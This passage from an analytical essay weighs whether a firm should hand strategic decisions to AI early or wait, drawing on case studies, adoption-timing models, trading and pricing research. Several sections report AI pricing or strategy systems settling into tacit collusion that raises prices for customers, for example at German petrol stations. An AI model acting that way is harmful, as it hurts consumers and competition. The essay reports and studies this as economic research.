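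By these figures, Meta needed about 2.4 times as many code changes for each new feature as before, so most of the extra code didn't reach users as new features. Incidents grew only slightly faster than features, with about 3% more per feature. But each incident seems to have taken longer to fix, perhaps because employees were repairing code they hadn't written.

The AI's weakness may not be why Meta dropped its restructuring plan. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, says the AI wasn't good enough, but Reuters couldn't establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind. Employees were in open revolt, and some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its spending on AI. Meta says the restructuring scenarios were a planning exercise and that it never assumed it would carry out all of them.

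Zuckerberg and his executives made the strategic decision to reorganise Meta around AI themselves. They handed over programming and other daily work, so the case is weak evidence about whether AI would have chosen a better strategy. It does show one advantage of moving in stages, because splitting the plan into two waves gave Meta a chance to stop after the first.

### How common is regret?

Surveys suggest that many firms have reversed AI layoffs, but the companies that ran the surveys have a commercial interest in the subject. Careerminds, which helps employers and workers through layoffs, surveyed 600 HR staff in February 2026. Only 8.4% said AI-driven restructuring had fully met expectations and they would do it the same way again, while 54.6% said the cuts hadn't been worth it because AI needed more human supervision than expected. Robert Half, a recruitment firm, surveyed more than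 2,000 American hiring managers. Among companies that had cut jobs because of AI, 32% later brought back the same or similar jobs.

Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, ran a similar survey in April 2025. According to Illingworth, 39% of the business leaders it questioned had cut jobs because of AI, and 55% of that group, or about 21% of all the leaders surveyed, admitted to mistakes in doing so. Leaders who admitted mistakes may still have been happy with most of their cuts.

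Some of these layoffs had little to do with AI. Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on technology, found that many businesses made cuts for financial reasons but blamed them on future AI, with no tested system ready to do the work. When such a firm regrets the cuts and rehires, it is correcting an ordinary cost cut, so its regret isn't evidence about delegating judgment to AI.

### Losses that come before gains

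People who favour early delegation can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the losses are a normal part of learning. *The Productivity J-Curve* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) presents the best-known theory of this kind. It argues that firms benefit from a major new technology only after redesigning their work around it, and that ordinary accounts record the cost of the redesign but not its value.

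Suppose a factory makes $100 million of goods a year. It adopts a new technology, and for a year its staff spend a tenth of their time working out new routines. Output falls to $90 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the factory has built something useful that its accounts don't count. Two years later, the routines are finished and output rises to $110 million. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, like a J. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied this idea to computers and software. They estimated that counting these hidden investments would have put US productivity about 16% above the official figure at the end of 2017.

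*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) found the same pattern in Census Bureau data on US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. AI use reduced productivity and profits in the short run, especially in older businesses. Companies that had adopted it before 2017 grew faster over time if they survived. This is probably the best large-scale evidence for going early, but it leaves out any early adopters that went bankrupt. The study also covers AI used in factories, where a firm can measure results much sooner than Alder can.

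It also found that, among older manufacturers, about a third of the losses came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking production targets, when they brought in AI. This finding is more useful to Birch, because it suggests a cautious firm might avoid some of the dip by keeping those practices.

A manager at Alder could also use the J-curve theory to describe every loss as an investment, because the early dip in a J-curve looks just like the start of a permanent decline. Checking what the money bought helps distinguish the two. Ford seems to have ended up with better inspection systems and people who know how to correct them. Zillow said it learned a tremendous amount, but it closed the business that could have used most of those lessons, and the money it lost by overpaying for houses did not make later purchases cheaper.

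Recent data on AI agents fit either reading. In a McKinsey survey from August 2026, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had little reason to play down the benefits. If the J-curve explains the flat figure, the companies that scaled up first should start to report gains over the next few years. If they don't, it will seem more likely that the money was wasted.

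### Cases that nobody hears about

Failures get more attention than quiet successes. Suppose 100 firms delegate some judgment to AI, and it goes badly for 30. If journalists report half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, readers hear about 15 failures and 7 successes, and may conclude that delegation fails about two-thirds of the time. A firm that delegates profitably may also keep quiet so that its rivals don't copy it. Early reports can instead be biased towards success, as they were when Klarna advertised its assistant's first month.

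Bankruptcies distort the record in the opposite direction. If 10 of the 30 failing firms in a group of 100 close, a survey a year later can reach only 90 firms and will count 20 failures, or 22% instead of 30%. Surveys of hiring managers have this problem because they can't include companies that have closed.

The famous reversals also make errors look more survivable than they may be. Zillow, Ford and Meta all had large businesses that could pay for a mistake. A start-up that overpaid for its first hundred houses would probably have closed, and few outsiders would have heard of it.

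The record also over-represents decisions that people can check. The bank could count its calls, Ford's customers reported faults, and Zillow's houses eventually sold at a price. Each company learned that something was wrong because it had results within a few years at most. A firm that let AI choose which markets to enter in 2024 may still be waiting for its results. If they are bad, its managers will be able to blame a recession, a new competitor or a change in the law.

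## Is it better to go first or to follow?

The value of Alder's head start depends on how long Birch takes to copy Alder and what happens to the lead after that.

### A two-year head start

Suppose, as before, that Alder grows by 30% a year and Birch by 20%, but this time Birch matches Alder's growth rate after two years. If Alder survives, it ends up about 17% larger than Birch ((1.3/1.2)² ≈ 1.17). But with a ruin rate of 5% a year, Alder has only about a 90% chance of surviving those two years, which reduces its expected lead to about 6%.

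| Years before Birch matches Alder | Alder's lead if it survives | Alder's expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% |
| 2 | 17% | 6% |
| 5 | 49% | 15% |

These figures include only the risk that Alder runs before Birch catches up. If the danger came from an immature system that the vendor has since fixed, Birch has avoided it. But if delegating is always that dangerous, Birch takes on the same risk when it copies Alder, and the comparison doesn't change.

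The arithmetic also keeps Alder's lead at 17% forever, which is unlikely. If Birch learns from Alder's mistakes and grows by 33% a year while Alder continues at 30%, Birch would catch up in about seven years. If being larger gets Alder cheaper materials or better engineers, it could instead pull further ahead.

### What could make a lead last?

*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) is the standard account of these forces. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology because it has learned more, it can take scarce assets before anyone else wants them, and its customers may find it hard to switch. The paper also lists advantages for latecomers, who can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, wait until the technology and the market are less uncertain, enter when a new technology makes the old one obsolete, and exploit the pioneer's reluctance to change.

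Learning from use lowers a battery factory's costs because every batch shows staff where the process wastes material. But Alder's research splits take years to assess, so in a two-year head start Alder would learn practical things, such as which data the system needs, but almost nothing about whether the system chooses well.

Private data has the same limitation. A lender that lets AI approve small loans collects thousands of repayment records in two years that a rival can't buy. Alder would have records of two research splits and no outcomes. So private data most helps firms whose decisions people can score, and in those markets a cautious rival soon gets the evidence it needs to delegate too.

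Scarce assets and switching costs don't depend on feedback. If Alder's system signs up the only two suppliers of an electrode material in year two, Birch can't undo that in year four. A carmaker that has designed a vehicle around Alder's supercapacitor won't redesign it just because Birch now makes a similar one. This seems the most likely way for early delegation to produce a lasting advantage. But a person with a good hunch could have signed the same contracts, so the advantage comes from delegation only if the system found the opportunity sooner or the committee would have been too slow to take it.

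Mistakes can last just as long. Lieberman and Montgomery's follow-up ten years later, *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998), points out that pioneers often miss the best opportunities because the market is still so uncertain, and may build up the wrong resources. If carmakers settle on a different electrode material, Alder will be left with two exclusive contracts that its rivals don't want.

### How have pioneers fared?

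For years, marketing research suggested that being first gave businesses a large advantage. Pioneers seemed to keep about 30% of their markets, and nearly half of them were market leaders. But many of these studies used a database called PIMS, in which businesses described themselves and 52% claimed to be pioneers. The data left out pioneers that had already gone out of business.

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) instead searched old sources for the real pioneers. They used information from 450 articles and 125 books, and preferred reports written while each market was still forming. For example, a 1960s magazine article described Howard Johnson's as a "Pioneer in restaurant franchising", where a modern reader would guess McDonald's.

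Golder and Tellis studied 50 product categories, from video recorders to chewing gum, and calculated results for the 36 in which they could identify the first firm to sell the product. Of those 36 pioneers, 17 (47%) had failed, meaning that sales under the original brand name had ended. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting failed ones as zero. Leaving out the failures raised the average to 19%, so survivor bias explains about half of the gap between their 10% and the 30% found in earlier studies. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to those studies misidentifying the pioneers.

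Only four of the 36 pioneers still led their markets. Golder and Tellis also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. On average, these firms entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in categories that began after the Second World War. Their average market share was 28%, only 8% had failed, and 53% still led.

That comparison is unfair to pioneers, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded, which leaves out the many followers that entered the same markets and failed. The study covered roughly 500 brands in 50 categories, or about ten per category. If each category had one pioneer and nine followers, and pioneers led in 11% of categories, then the average follower had about a 10% chance of leading (89% divided by nine). On this rough estimate, going first barely changed a firm's chance of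 leading. Birch can therefore cite the study as evidence that pioneers often lose, but it doesn't show that followers usually win.

A pioneer may also profit without keeping its market share. Among the post-war categories, the typical pioneer led for five years and may have earned good money in that time. The Los Angeles Times (1996) quotes a critic who thought the 47% failure rate was overstated because many start-ups disappear by selling themselves at a profit. Alder's founder might be very happy with such a sale.

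Later work suggests that what a firm does after entering matters a great deal. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes how a latecomer can overtake a pioneer by finding a better position in the market or by innovating. Maxim was the first freeze-dried coffee, for example, but Taster's Choice overtook it. Market leadership can also last a long time. Golder, Irwin and Mitra tracked the leading brands in 125 categories between 1921 and 2010. According to ARF's summary of their findings, *Key Elements of Long-Term Market Leadership*, half of the leaders lost their position within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product, and those that lost it almost never got it back. That is encouraging for Alder if delegating makes it the market leader, whether or not it delegated first.

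These studies are all about products, though, and delegation is a way of making decisions. Shoppers may stay loyal to the first brand they tried, but carmakers don't choose a battery based on whether an AI system set the supplier's research budget. Delegating early gives Alder a first-mover advantage only if it also makes Alder early with something customers care about.

### Why waiting can pay

Firms are often slow to adopt even technologies that work. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a breakthrough in steelmaking. It dates from 1949, but no major American steel producer adopted it until 1964. It accounted for 12% of the industry's capacity in 1968 and 80% by 1980. If rivals are that slow, a pioneer could have a long lead even without keeping its methods secret.

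Hoppe's survey also explains why such delays can be sensible. In a 1982 model by Richard Jensen, a firm doesn't know whether a new technology will pay. It receives a stream of good and bad signs, updates its belief after each one, and adopts once it is confident enough. A small expected profit isn't enough to justify adopting immediately, because the firm might learn by waiting that it should stay out.

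For example, say Birch thinks there is a 50% chance that delegating works, and will delegate once it is 90% sure. Each year it gets one sign, which is favourable 80% of the time if delegating works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A favourable sign multiplies the odds by four and an unfavourable one divides them by four. Birch therefore needs two more favourable signs than unfavourable ones, which makes it 94% sure. If delegating does work, reaching that point takes a little over three years on average.

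Firms that are better at gathering information should set a stricter standard for adopting, since they have more to gain by waiting. Hoppe cites Allen Weiss's study of circuit-board manufacturers, which found that firms with more skill and knowledge were less inclined to adopt a new process early. If the same is true of delegating decisions to AI, the early adopters may include many firms poorly equipped to judge it.

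Jensen's model has one firm and no rivals. Hoppe added a second firm in *Second-mover advantages in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty* (2000). Both firms can adopt a technology that raises profits with probability p and otherwise brings no benefit. As soon as one firm adopts it, both learn whether it raises profits, and the other firm then decides whether to adopt it too.

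Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose delegating costs $10 million to set up. If it works, the first firm to do it earns $30 million and the second $18 million, before subtracting that cost. If it doesn't work, it earns nothing. In millions of dollars, going first is worth 30p − 10 on average. Going second is worth 8p, because the second firm spends its $10 million only after seeing that delegating works. Going first is better if

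30p − 10 > 8p, so p > 45%

If p is 70%, the first firm can expect to gain $11 million and the second $5.6 million. If p is 30%, the first can expect to lose $1 million and the second to gain $2.4 million.

In Hoppe's model, the firms also choose when to adopt, and adoption gets cheaper over time. If p is high, each firm tries to adopt slightly before the other, until adopting early costs so much that going first is worth no more than going second. If p is low, each would rather let the other take the risk. A small fall in p can therefore make both firms better off by ending the rush. For Alder, this means that a head start that looks valuable may be worth little once several firms are competing for it.

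Waiting can also get a firm a better version of the technology. A steelmaker that bought a furnace too early was stuck with it for decades, but Alder can usually replace its AI model by changing a subscription. Alder's main disadvantage from going early is that it can't so easily restore a committee it has dissolved or cancel contracts that an older model signed.

The evidence that firms behave like this is patchy. Hoppe's survey mentions a study of American newspapers in the 1960s, which found that a paper was less likely to install a new kind of printing press after its only local rival had closed. This suggests papers with a rival were hurrying to get ahead of it. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered.

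### When a follower has little to see

Hoppe's second firm does well because it learns everything from the first firm's experience, but Birch would learn very little from Alder's. Suppose the yearly sign is favourable 55% of the time if delegating works and 45% of the time if it doesn't. Birch would then need eleven more good signs than bad ones to be 90% sure that delegating works, which would take 110 years on average even if it does. Twenty pioneers with independent results would shorten the wait to between five and six years, but firms that rely on the same model may succeed or fail together.

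Leading becomes more attractive when Birch can't see whether Alder's delegation worked. If p is 40% and Birch could see the result, Birch could expect $3.2 million from following, while Alder could expect $2 million from leading. If Birch can't see it, following would lose $2.8 million on average, so Birch stays out and gets nothing. Leading is then the better choice at any p above 33%, instead of 45%. Alder doesn't need to keep its results secret, because nobody can learn much from them.

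This is probably the strongest argument for early delegation in the research on adoption timing. A serious weakness is that Alder can't judge its own results any better than Birch can. The first firm in Hoppe's model finds out at once when the technology has failed, but Alder might continue for years with a system that chooses badly. If an unnoticed failure costs another $15 million in bad decisions, Alder comes out ahead only if p is above 56%, a higher threshold than when everyone could see the result.

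Birch also has options that these models leave out. It can't judge Alder's decisions, but it can see many of them. If Alder builds a supercapacitor plant, hires electrochemists and files patents, Birch can make the same investment without handing its own strategic decisions to AI. It would be investing later than Alder, though, and might be copying a mistake.

Alder's good luck could also persuade Birch to delegate when it shouldn't. If Alder grows quickly for three years because demand for batteries is booming, Birch's shareholders may question why it still has a committee. If Birch then copies Alder, Alder can lose its lead even though nobody has learned whether delegating works.

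### How quickly trading profits shrank

Unlike Alder, traders see their results within days and can copy a good method quickly. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested whether traders could use language models to profit from news. They gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended, and asked whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. Their simulated strategy bought shares in companies with good news, bet against those with bad news, and changed its positions every day.

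After overnight news, prices tended to keep moving in the direction GPT-4 had indicated for about two days. Trading in that direction earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs, although Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have profited from it. They measured the strategy's performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much its returns vary. A higher ratio means more return for the same risk.

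| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

The ratio fell by more than 80% while language models became much more capable and popular. A fall would be expected if traders were using the models to react to news faster, leaving less profit for latecomers. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions could also have contributed.

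The dates are a reason for even more caution. More than half of the fall came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT didn't launch until November 2022. Some hedge funds were already adopting generative AI that year, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so it can't have produced the returns of 2021 and 2022. The first figure also covers only one quarter, and by a standard approximation, a Sharpe ratio from so short a period has a margin of error of about 4 in either direction. The decline looks real, but it's hard to say how much of it came from imitation.

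The record of funds that let AI choose their investments isn't much better for pioneers. Chen and Ren (2022), in *Do AI-Powered Mutual Funds Perform Better?*, found that such funds beat similar funds run by people, partly because they spent less on trading, but didn't beat the market, so an investor would have lost nothing by buying a cheap index fund instead. The title of a newer benchmark of trading agents, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), states a similar result. Beta is the return from exposure to the market as a whole, and alpha is any return beyond that from skill. The benchmark is designed to stop models from using information from after the date of each trade, which can make simulated profits look far better than real ones.

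Alder's advantage might fade more slowly than a trader's, because a successful research programme takes longer to recognise and copy. A trader who found the method would have known within weeks that it worked, and anyone could have typed the same headlines into the same model. But Alder, unlike the traders, could keep paying for an advantage without knowing that it had lost it or never had it.

### Having the model and knowing how to use it

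Both firms in the example can buy the same AI system, but a developer could instead keep its best model for itself or a few chosen customers. How long that exclusivity would be valuable depends partly on how soon open-weight models, which anyone can run, catch up. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that, since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

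At the growth rates used earlier, a firm whose only advantage was four months' exclusive use of a better model would end up less than 3% larger than its rival. The delay may be longer for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and argues that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. Even if the delay doubled to eight months, the firm's lead would be only about 5%. None of these indexes measures strategic judgment. In Allen and McDonald's battery simulation, several newer models did worse than older ones, so a firm with exclusive use of the newest model might not have the best one for strategy.

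Getting a system is also much easier than making an organisation work with it. American companies were expected to spend about $50 billion in 1997 on "re-engineering", or redesigning how they worked, often around computers. *Strategic Adoption of a New Technology under Uncertain Implementation* reports a belief that two-thirds of these projects would fail because staff resisted the changes and senior executives didn't agree on them. Birch could buy Alder's system in an afternoon and still need years to learn what data to give it, how to phrase its objectives, which contracts it may sign and how to get factory managers to carry out its decisions. If this know-how is hard to copy, it could give Alder a lasting lead even though the model itself doesn't.

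Chess offers some support for this idea. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared ordinary tournaments with ones in which people played with the help of chess programs. When everyone had strong programs, some players still did consistently better than others, and skill at working with the programs was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at ordinary chess. Birch's experienced committee members may therefore not be the ones who would get the most from an AI system, and Birch might not find out who would until it tried one.

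However, chess players know after every game whether they won, so they can practise working with a program and see themselves improve. Alder's managers could spend five years refining how they brief their system and become more confident without getting any better at it. The skills they can test, such as connecting the system to the accounts, are ones that a consultant or former employee could bring to Birch.

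Birch can learn some of it without delegating. It could have the system produce a full research split every year, with matching contracts and hiring plans, and file them while the committee makes the real decision. Its staff would learn to prepare the data and write the instructions, and if good evidence for delegating ever emerged, Birch could switch within months instead of years. But it wouldn't learn how its engineers, suppliers and lenders would react to a decision that no person at Birch had made.

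## What happens to the advantage when every rival delegates?

Suppose Birch dissolves its committee and every other battery maker does the same. Alder may keep the contracts and factories it gained while it was ahead, but delegating no longer sets it apart. Its future profits depend on how the companies' AI strategists behave. The systems might compete away the profit in every good market position, as high-speed trading firms now compete for fractions of a cent per trade. Or each system might keep its company in a profitable position and avoid competing with the others.

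*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* explores both possibilities with a mathematical model. In the model, AI systems learn to forecast almost perfectly and can earn high profits, but they may stop trying new strategies long before they find the best ones.

### How the systems choose

Each firm in the model owns an AI system and does whatever it recommends. The system has a catalogue of business models, each describing a set of activities and the resources they need. The catalogue is finite but can hold trillions of entries, including combinations that no firm has tried. The system also has a list of results it can record, such as cash flow and market share, and a set of theories about how choices lead to results. It starts by giving every theory some probability of being true.

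In each period, the system updates those probabilities using the latest results. It then forecasts the firm's profits under every business model in the catalogue over a fixed number of future periods, giving later profits less weight. It picks the business model with the highest forecast, the firm adopts it, and the system records the results. The system gets no data on what the other business models would have earned.

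The paper proves that after some finite time the market will almost certainly reach an approximate self-confirming equilibrium. In this state, every system picks the best option according to its own forecasts. Those forecasts are nearly right for what the firm actually does, meaning that the predicted probability of any event the firm might experience is within a small amount, ε, of the true probability. Forecasts for untried options can still be badly wrong.

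### How a good option stays untried

Suppose past results show Alder's system that option A earns $10 million a year. The system estimates that option B would earn $8 million, but B would really earn $14 million. The system picks A every year and A earns what it predicted, so nothing corrects the estimate for B.

A good strategist might try B just to learn more about it, and the systems in the model can do the same because their forecasts account for what they would learn. Suppose Alder's system gives B a 20% chance of earning $14 million and an 80% chance of earning $6.5 million, which averages $8 million, and a one-year trial would show which is right. The trial costs $2 million in expected profit. It has a 20% chance of adding $4 million to profit in every later year, which is worth $0.8 million a year on average. If we ignore discounting, the system must look at least four years ahead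 before it will try B. If it gives B only a 5% chance of earning $14 million, with the same average, it must look at least twelve years ahead.

Bad luck can have the same effect. If Alder tries B in the year a fire closes its factory, the system may lower its estimate of B and never try it again.

In the paper's example, two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each firm's system can choose an output of 22.5, 30 or 45. At the start, it estimates that these would earn 837, 778 and 534, so both systems choose 22.5. The table shows what three combinations really earn, leaving out the random noise the paper adds to prices.

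| Alder's output | Birch's output | Price | Alder's profit | Birch's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,013 | 1,013 |
| 22.5 | 30 | 47.5 | 844 | 1,125 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |

Both firms keep producing 22.5, and neither system learns that its firm could earn 1,125 if it alone produced 30. Together the firms earn as much as a monopoly would, although they have made no agreement and neither has threatened to punish the other for cutting prices. Because of the systems' mistaken estimates, each firm earns more than it would if both produced 30, the normal result of competition in this market, and customers pay 55 instead of 40.

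An outsider might not notice that either firm had stopped looking for new strategies, because a firm whose business model is to research customers and launch new products could keep producing successful ones for years without changing that model. A long record of accurate forecasts would not show that Alder's system is a good strategist, since a system that has overlooked a much better option can have the same record.

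### Why profitable firms leave the system alone

Human managers can restart the search by adding a business model that the system could not have built from its existing catalogue. For example, a retailer's catalogue might contain only selling cheaply and selling high quality to everyone. If the marketing managers discover that customers disagree about what counts as high quality, they can add options aimed at particular groups. The system then starts learning again, and the market eventually reaches a new equilibrium that may be better for the retailer.

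The managers must first decide that the search is worth the trouble. In the paper, a manager looks for a more efficient business model and succeeds with probability η. The savings would be worth S in total, and the firm's current profits are worth V. D is a number below 1 that reflects the delay while the systems relearn, and K is the cost of searching and of any disruption that follows. Finally, ω is the probability that the market becomes comfortable again instead of turning fiercely competitive. The manager searches if

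ηD(2ω − 1)S > K + η(1 − D)V

Current profits appear only on the right side, so a manager has less reason to search when the firm is doing well. Suppose η is 0.5, D is 0.95, ω is 0.8, S is $20 million and K is $2 million. The left side is then $5.7 million. If V is $100 million, the right side is $4.5 million and the manager searches. If V is $200 million, the right side is $7 million and she leaves the system alone.

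This formula probably makes searching look too attractive. The paper describes a competitive market in which profits fall almost to zero, but the formula subtracts only the value of the savings. With V at $100 million, under the formula the manager should search if she is at least 74% sure that the market will become comfortable again. If competition wiped out the firm's profits, she would need to be about 91% sure.

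Firms that can raise money cheaply give more weight to distant gains, so the paper predicts more new business models from utilities, conglomerates and state-backed companies. It also predicts that much of the new thinking will come from start-ups, which have no established position to protect.

### What Birch could gain by keeping its committee

Suppose Birch keeps its committee while everyone else delegates. In the two-firm example, Birch doesn't need a new idea to gain from this. If its managers tried producing 30 as an experiment, its profit would rise by 11%, from 1,013 to 1,125. Alder's profit would fall to 844, but its system would still predict only 778 from producing 30, so Alder probably wouldn't change its output. Birch would then have a durable edge because it had kept people who were willing to question the system.

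Birch would have to pick the right experiment, though. Most of the trillions of entries in the catalogue are presumably bad, and a committee that often overrules an accurate system will usually lose money. If Birch is already earning high profits, its managers also have the same reason as other firms' managers not to experiment.

Alder could copy this part of Birch's approach without giving up delegation. The paper recommends that AI make the frequent choices while managers periodically review which options it can consider. But Alder needs people who know the business well enough to notice which options are missing, and Ford's experience suggests that a firm can lose such people without realising what they knew.

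The model also overstates how long Birch could keep the benefit of a new business model, because rivals' systems observe its effect on their own results but never add it to their catalogues. Real rivals could read about it in the trade press and copy it, just as Birch could copy Alder.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The most disputed assumption is that only people expand the catalogue on purpose. The paper argues that people can sense that they are missing something before they know what it is, and then look for it. A language model can write that "there may be factors I have not considered", but according to the paper, this is a phrase learned from text and doesn't change how the model searches. The paper acknowledges that some colleagues object to this assumption, and it leaves open whether the difference between people and AI will last.

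Some of the paper's evidence is out of date. It cites a 2023 finding that AI systems did much worse than people on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles designed to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on the original puzzles using a very large amount of computing power. Solving puzzles is different from noticing that a list of strategies is incomplete, but the result makes it riskier to assume that only people can notice such gaps. An AI system that could add its own options might still get stuck if it judged that no untried option was worth trying.

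The model also assumes that the link between choices and results never changes. In a real battery market, a new material or a trade war could make the old forecasts fail and push the systems to experiment again. The paper proves that the market eventually settles, but it sets no limit on how long this takes. Alder chooses its research split once a year and waits years for the result, so its system could still be forecasting badly decades from now. The model is much better suited to decisions that get frequent feedback.

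Other assumptions favour AI. One of each system's theories must be correct, and each system must really aim to maximise its firm's value, which rules out Christiano's worry about systems that pursue something else. Getting stuck is therefore possible even if the AI is not incompetent or misaligned.

People also get stuck by learning only from what they have already tried. The paper cites work by Repenning and Sterman (2002) on managers who invested too little in improving their processes for this reason. Birch's committee might likewise keep funding the core battery, so keeping people in charge helps only if they look for alternatives.

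### When delegating is good for one and bad for all

Firms in the Strategy Science model can be comfortably profitable when they delegate, but in other models everyone who delegates ends up worse off. Hila's *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes people who can either check an AI system's work or delegate by accepting it with little scrutiny. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each person does better by delegating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had checked.

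Hila specifies only the order of the payoffs, so these numbers are made up. If both people check, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one checks, the one who delegates gets 5 and the one who checks gets 0. Each person gets more by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and each gets 1.

In this account, the person who delegates saves effort immediately, while everyone who relies on the work shares the cost of its errors. People also benefit from working the same way as others. Hila writes the value of delegating as

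P/C + rn

where P is the quality of the work, C is the effort it takes, n is the share of people who delegate, and r measures the benefit of fitting in. Suppose effort is 2 and r is 3, and quality falls from 8 to 4 as delegation spreads from nobody to everybody. The value of delegating rises from 4 to 5 even though the work is half as good. This is what Hila calls delegation lock-in.

The outcome isn't inevitable. A minority may keep checking because they care about understanding or accuracy, and institutions can require audits or make people disclose how they used AI. Lock-in can also break down if enough undetected errors build up.

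The dilemma is about individual users. It applies to Alder and Birch only if a firm that delegates does better than one that checks, and early delegators have not yet shown this. Rivals may also benefit from each other's mistakes instead of sharing the harm. The dilemma would fit better if battery makers relied on each other's work, for example by feeding their systems market forecasts written by other firms' systems.

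Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, offers a different reason why people might use AI too much. In this preliminary paper, people who hand more of their thinking to AI produce more now but gradually lose the ability to work without it. Anyone whose output y falls below the average ȳ also pays a penalty, such as lower wages. Their payoff is

y − χ(ȳ − y)

where χ measures the competitive pressure.

If we treat the people in this model as firms, an invented example shows how fear of falling behind could spread delegation. Suppose χ is 0.5 and there are many firms, each producing 90 without delegating and 120 with it. Lost skills also reduce a delegating firm's payoff by 35. If nobody delegates, each firm gets 90. A firm that delegates alone gets 120 − 35 = 85, so no firm wants to go first. But if all the others delegate, a firm that holds out produces 30 less than they do and gets 90 − 0.5 ×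 30 = 75. It would do better to delegate and get 85, although every firm would have been better off if none had delegated.

Here a firm delegates only if enough of its rivals already have, whereas in Hila's dilemma it would delegate regardless of what they did. With these figures, the tipping point is one-third of the market. A few early delegators who overestimate their AI could push cautious firms into delegating too. The early delegators would be making a mistake and would gain no lasting lead, but Birch would still have to respond.

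Meng's calculation doesn't quite capture this process. The penalty drops out when Meng calculates how much AI each person uses, because everyone ends up exactly at the average. It returns only when Meng calculates a tax to discourage overuse. The case for the tax also rests on two harms that individuals ignore: their AI use raises the risk of a failure that hits everyone at once, and it leaves society with fewer people who can catch AI's errors.

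Periods without AI failures make the problem worse in this model, because people judge the risk by how often they have seen AI fail. If each year without a failure lowers their estimate by a tenth, an estimate of 30% falls to about 10% in ten years, even as their skills decline and the true risk grows. When a failure comes, pressure to keep up output may lead them to fix it with more AI. However, Meng accepts that people who understood how their growing reliance affected the risk might not become more relaxed.

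Experiments show that delegation can also help a group. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews games in which players had to reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups succeeded more often when the players chose or programmed software agents to play for them. One explanation is that players who delegated couldn't abandon their plan in anger halfway through the game. The gains were very unequal, though, and most players said they would rather play for themselves. Other experiments in the review found that people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated. The players in the shared-target games had also chosen or written their agents' strategies, so they knew far more about what they were delegating than Alder does.

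### What happened at German petrol stations

German petrol stations gained wide access to pricing software in 2017, which let researchers see what happens when real competitors delegate. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes came around the time the software became widely available.

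Comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station might buy it in response to a change in local competition. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict whether the station would adopt, since a decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on conditions around any one station.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues measured each station's margin, the gap between what it pays for fuel and what drivers pay at the pump. In areas with only two stations, the average margin didn't change when one station adopted the pricing software, but it rose by 28% when both did. A margin of 8 cents a litre, for example, would become just over 10 cents.

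A version from the following year reports that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. If the software had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern suggests that stations competed less fiercely once their rivals had also adopted. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter article about the same research, also concludes that the software may have softened competition. The programs might have learned that undercutting a rival is unprofitable, or the vendors might have helped their customers coordinate.

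These results fit the high-profit equilibrium better than Hila's dilemma, because stations that delegated together earned higher margins while drivers paid more. They also offer little support for moving first, since margins rose only once both stations had the software, by which point neither had an edge. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because an average for the area could hide a gain for the first station at its neighbour's expense, and a station with the same margin could still earn more by selling more fuel.

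The study also can't show whether the programs missed better prices, because nobody knows what the untried prices would have earned. Petrol station software gets data on a rival's prices and the station's own sales almost at once, so it can learn far faster than a system that divides a research budget. The results therefore help show how profits change when competitors all delegate, but they don't show whether AI would make Alder's decision well.

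## Does the argument hold between states?

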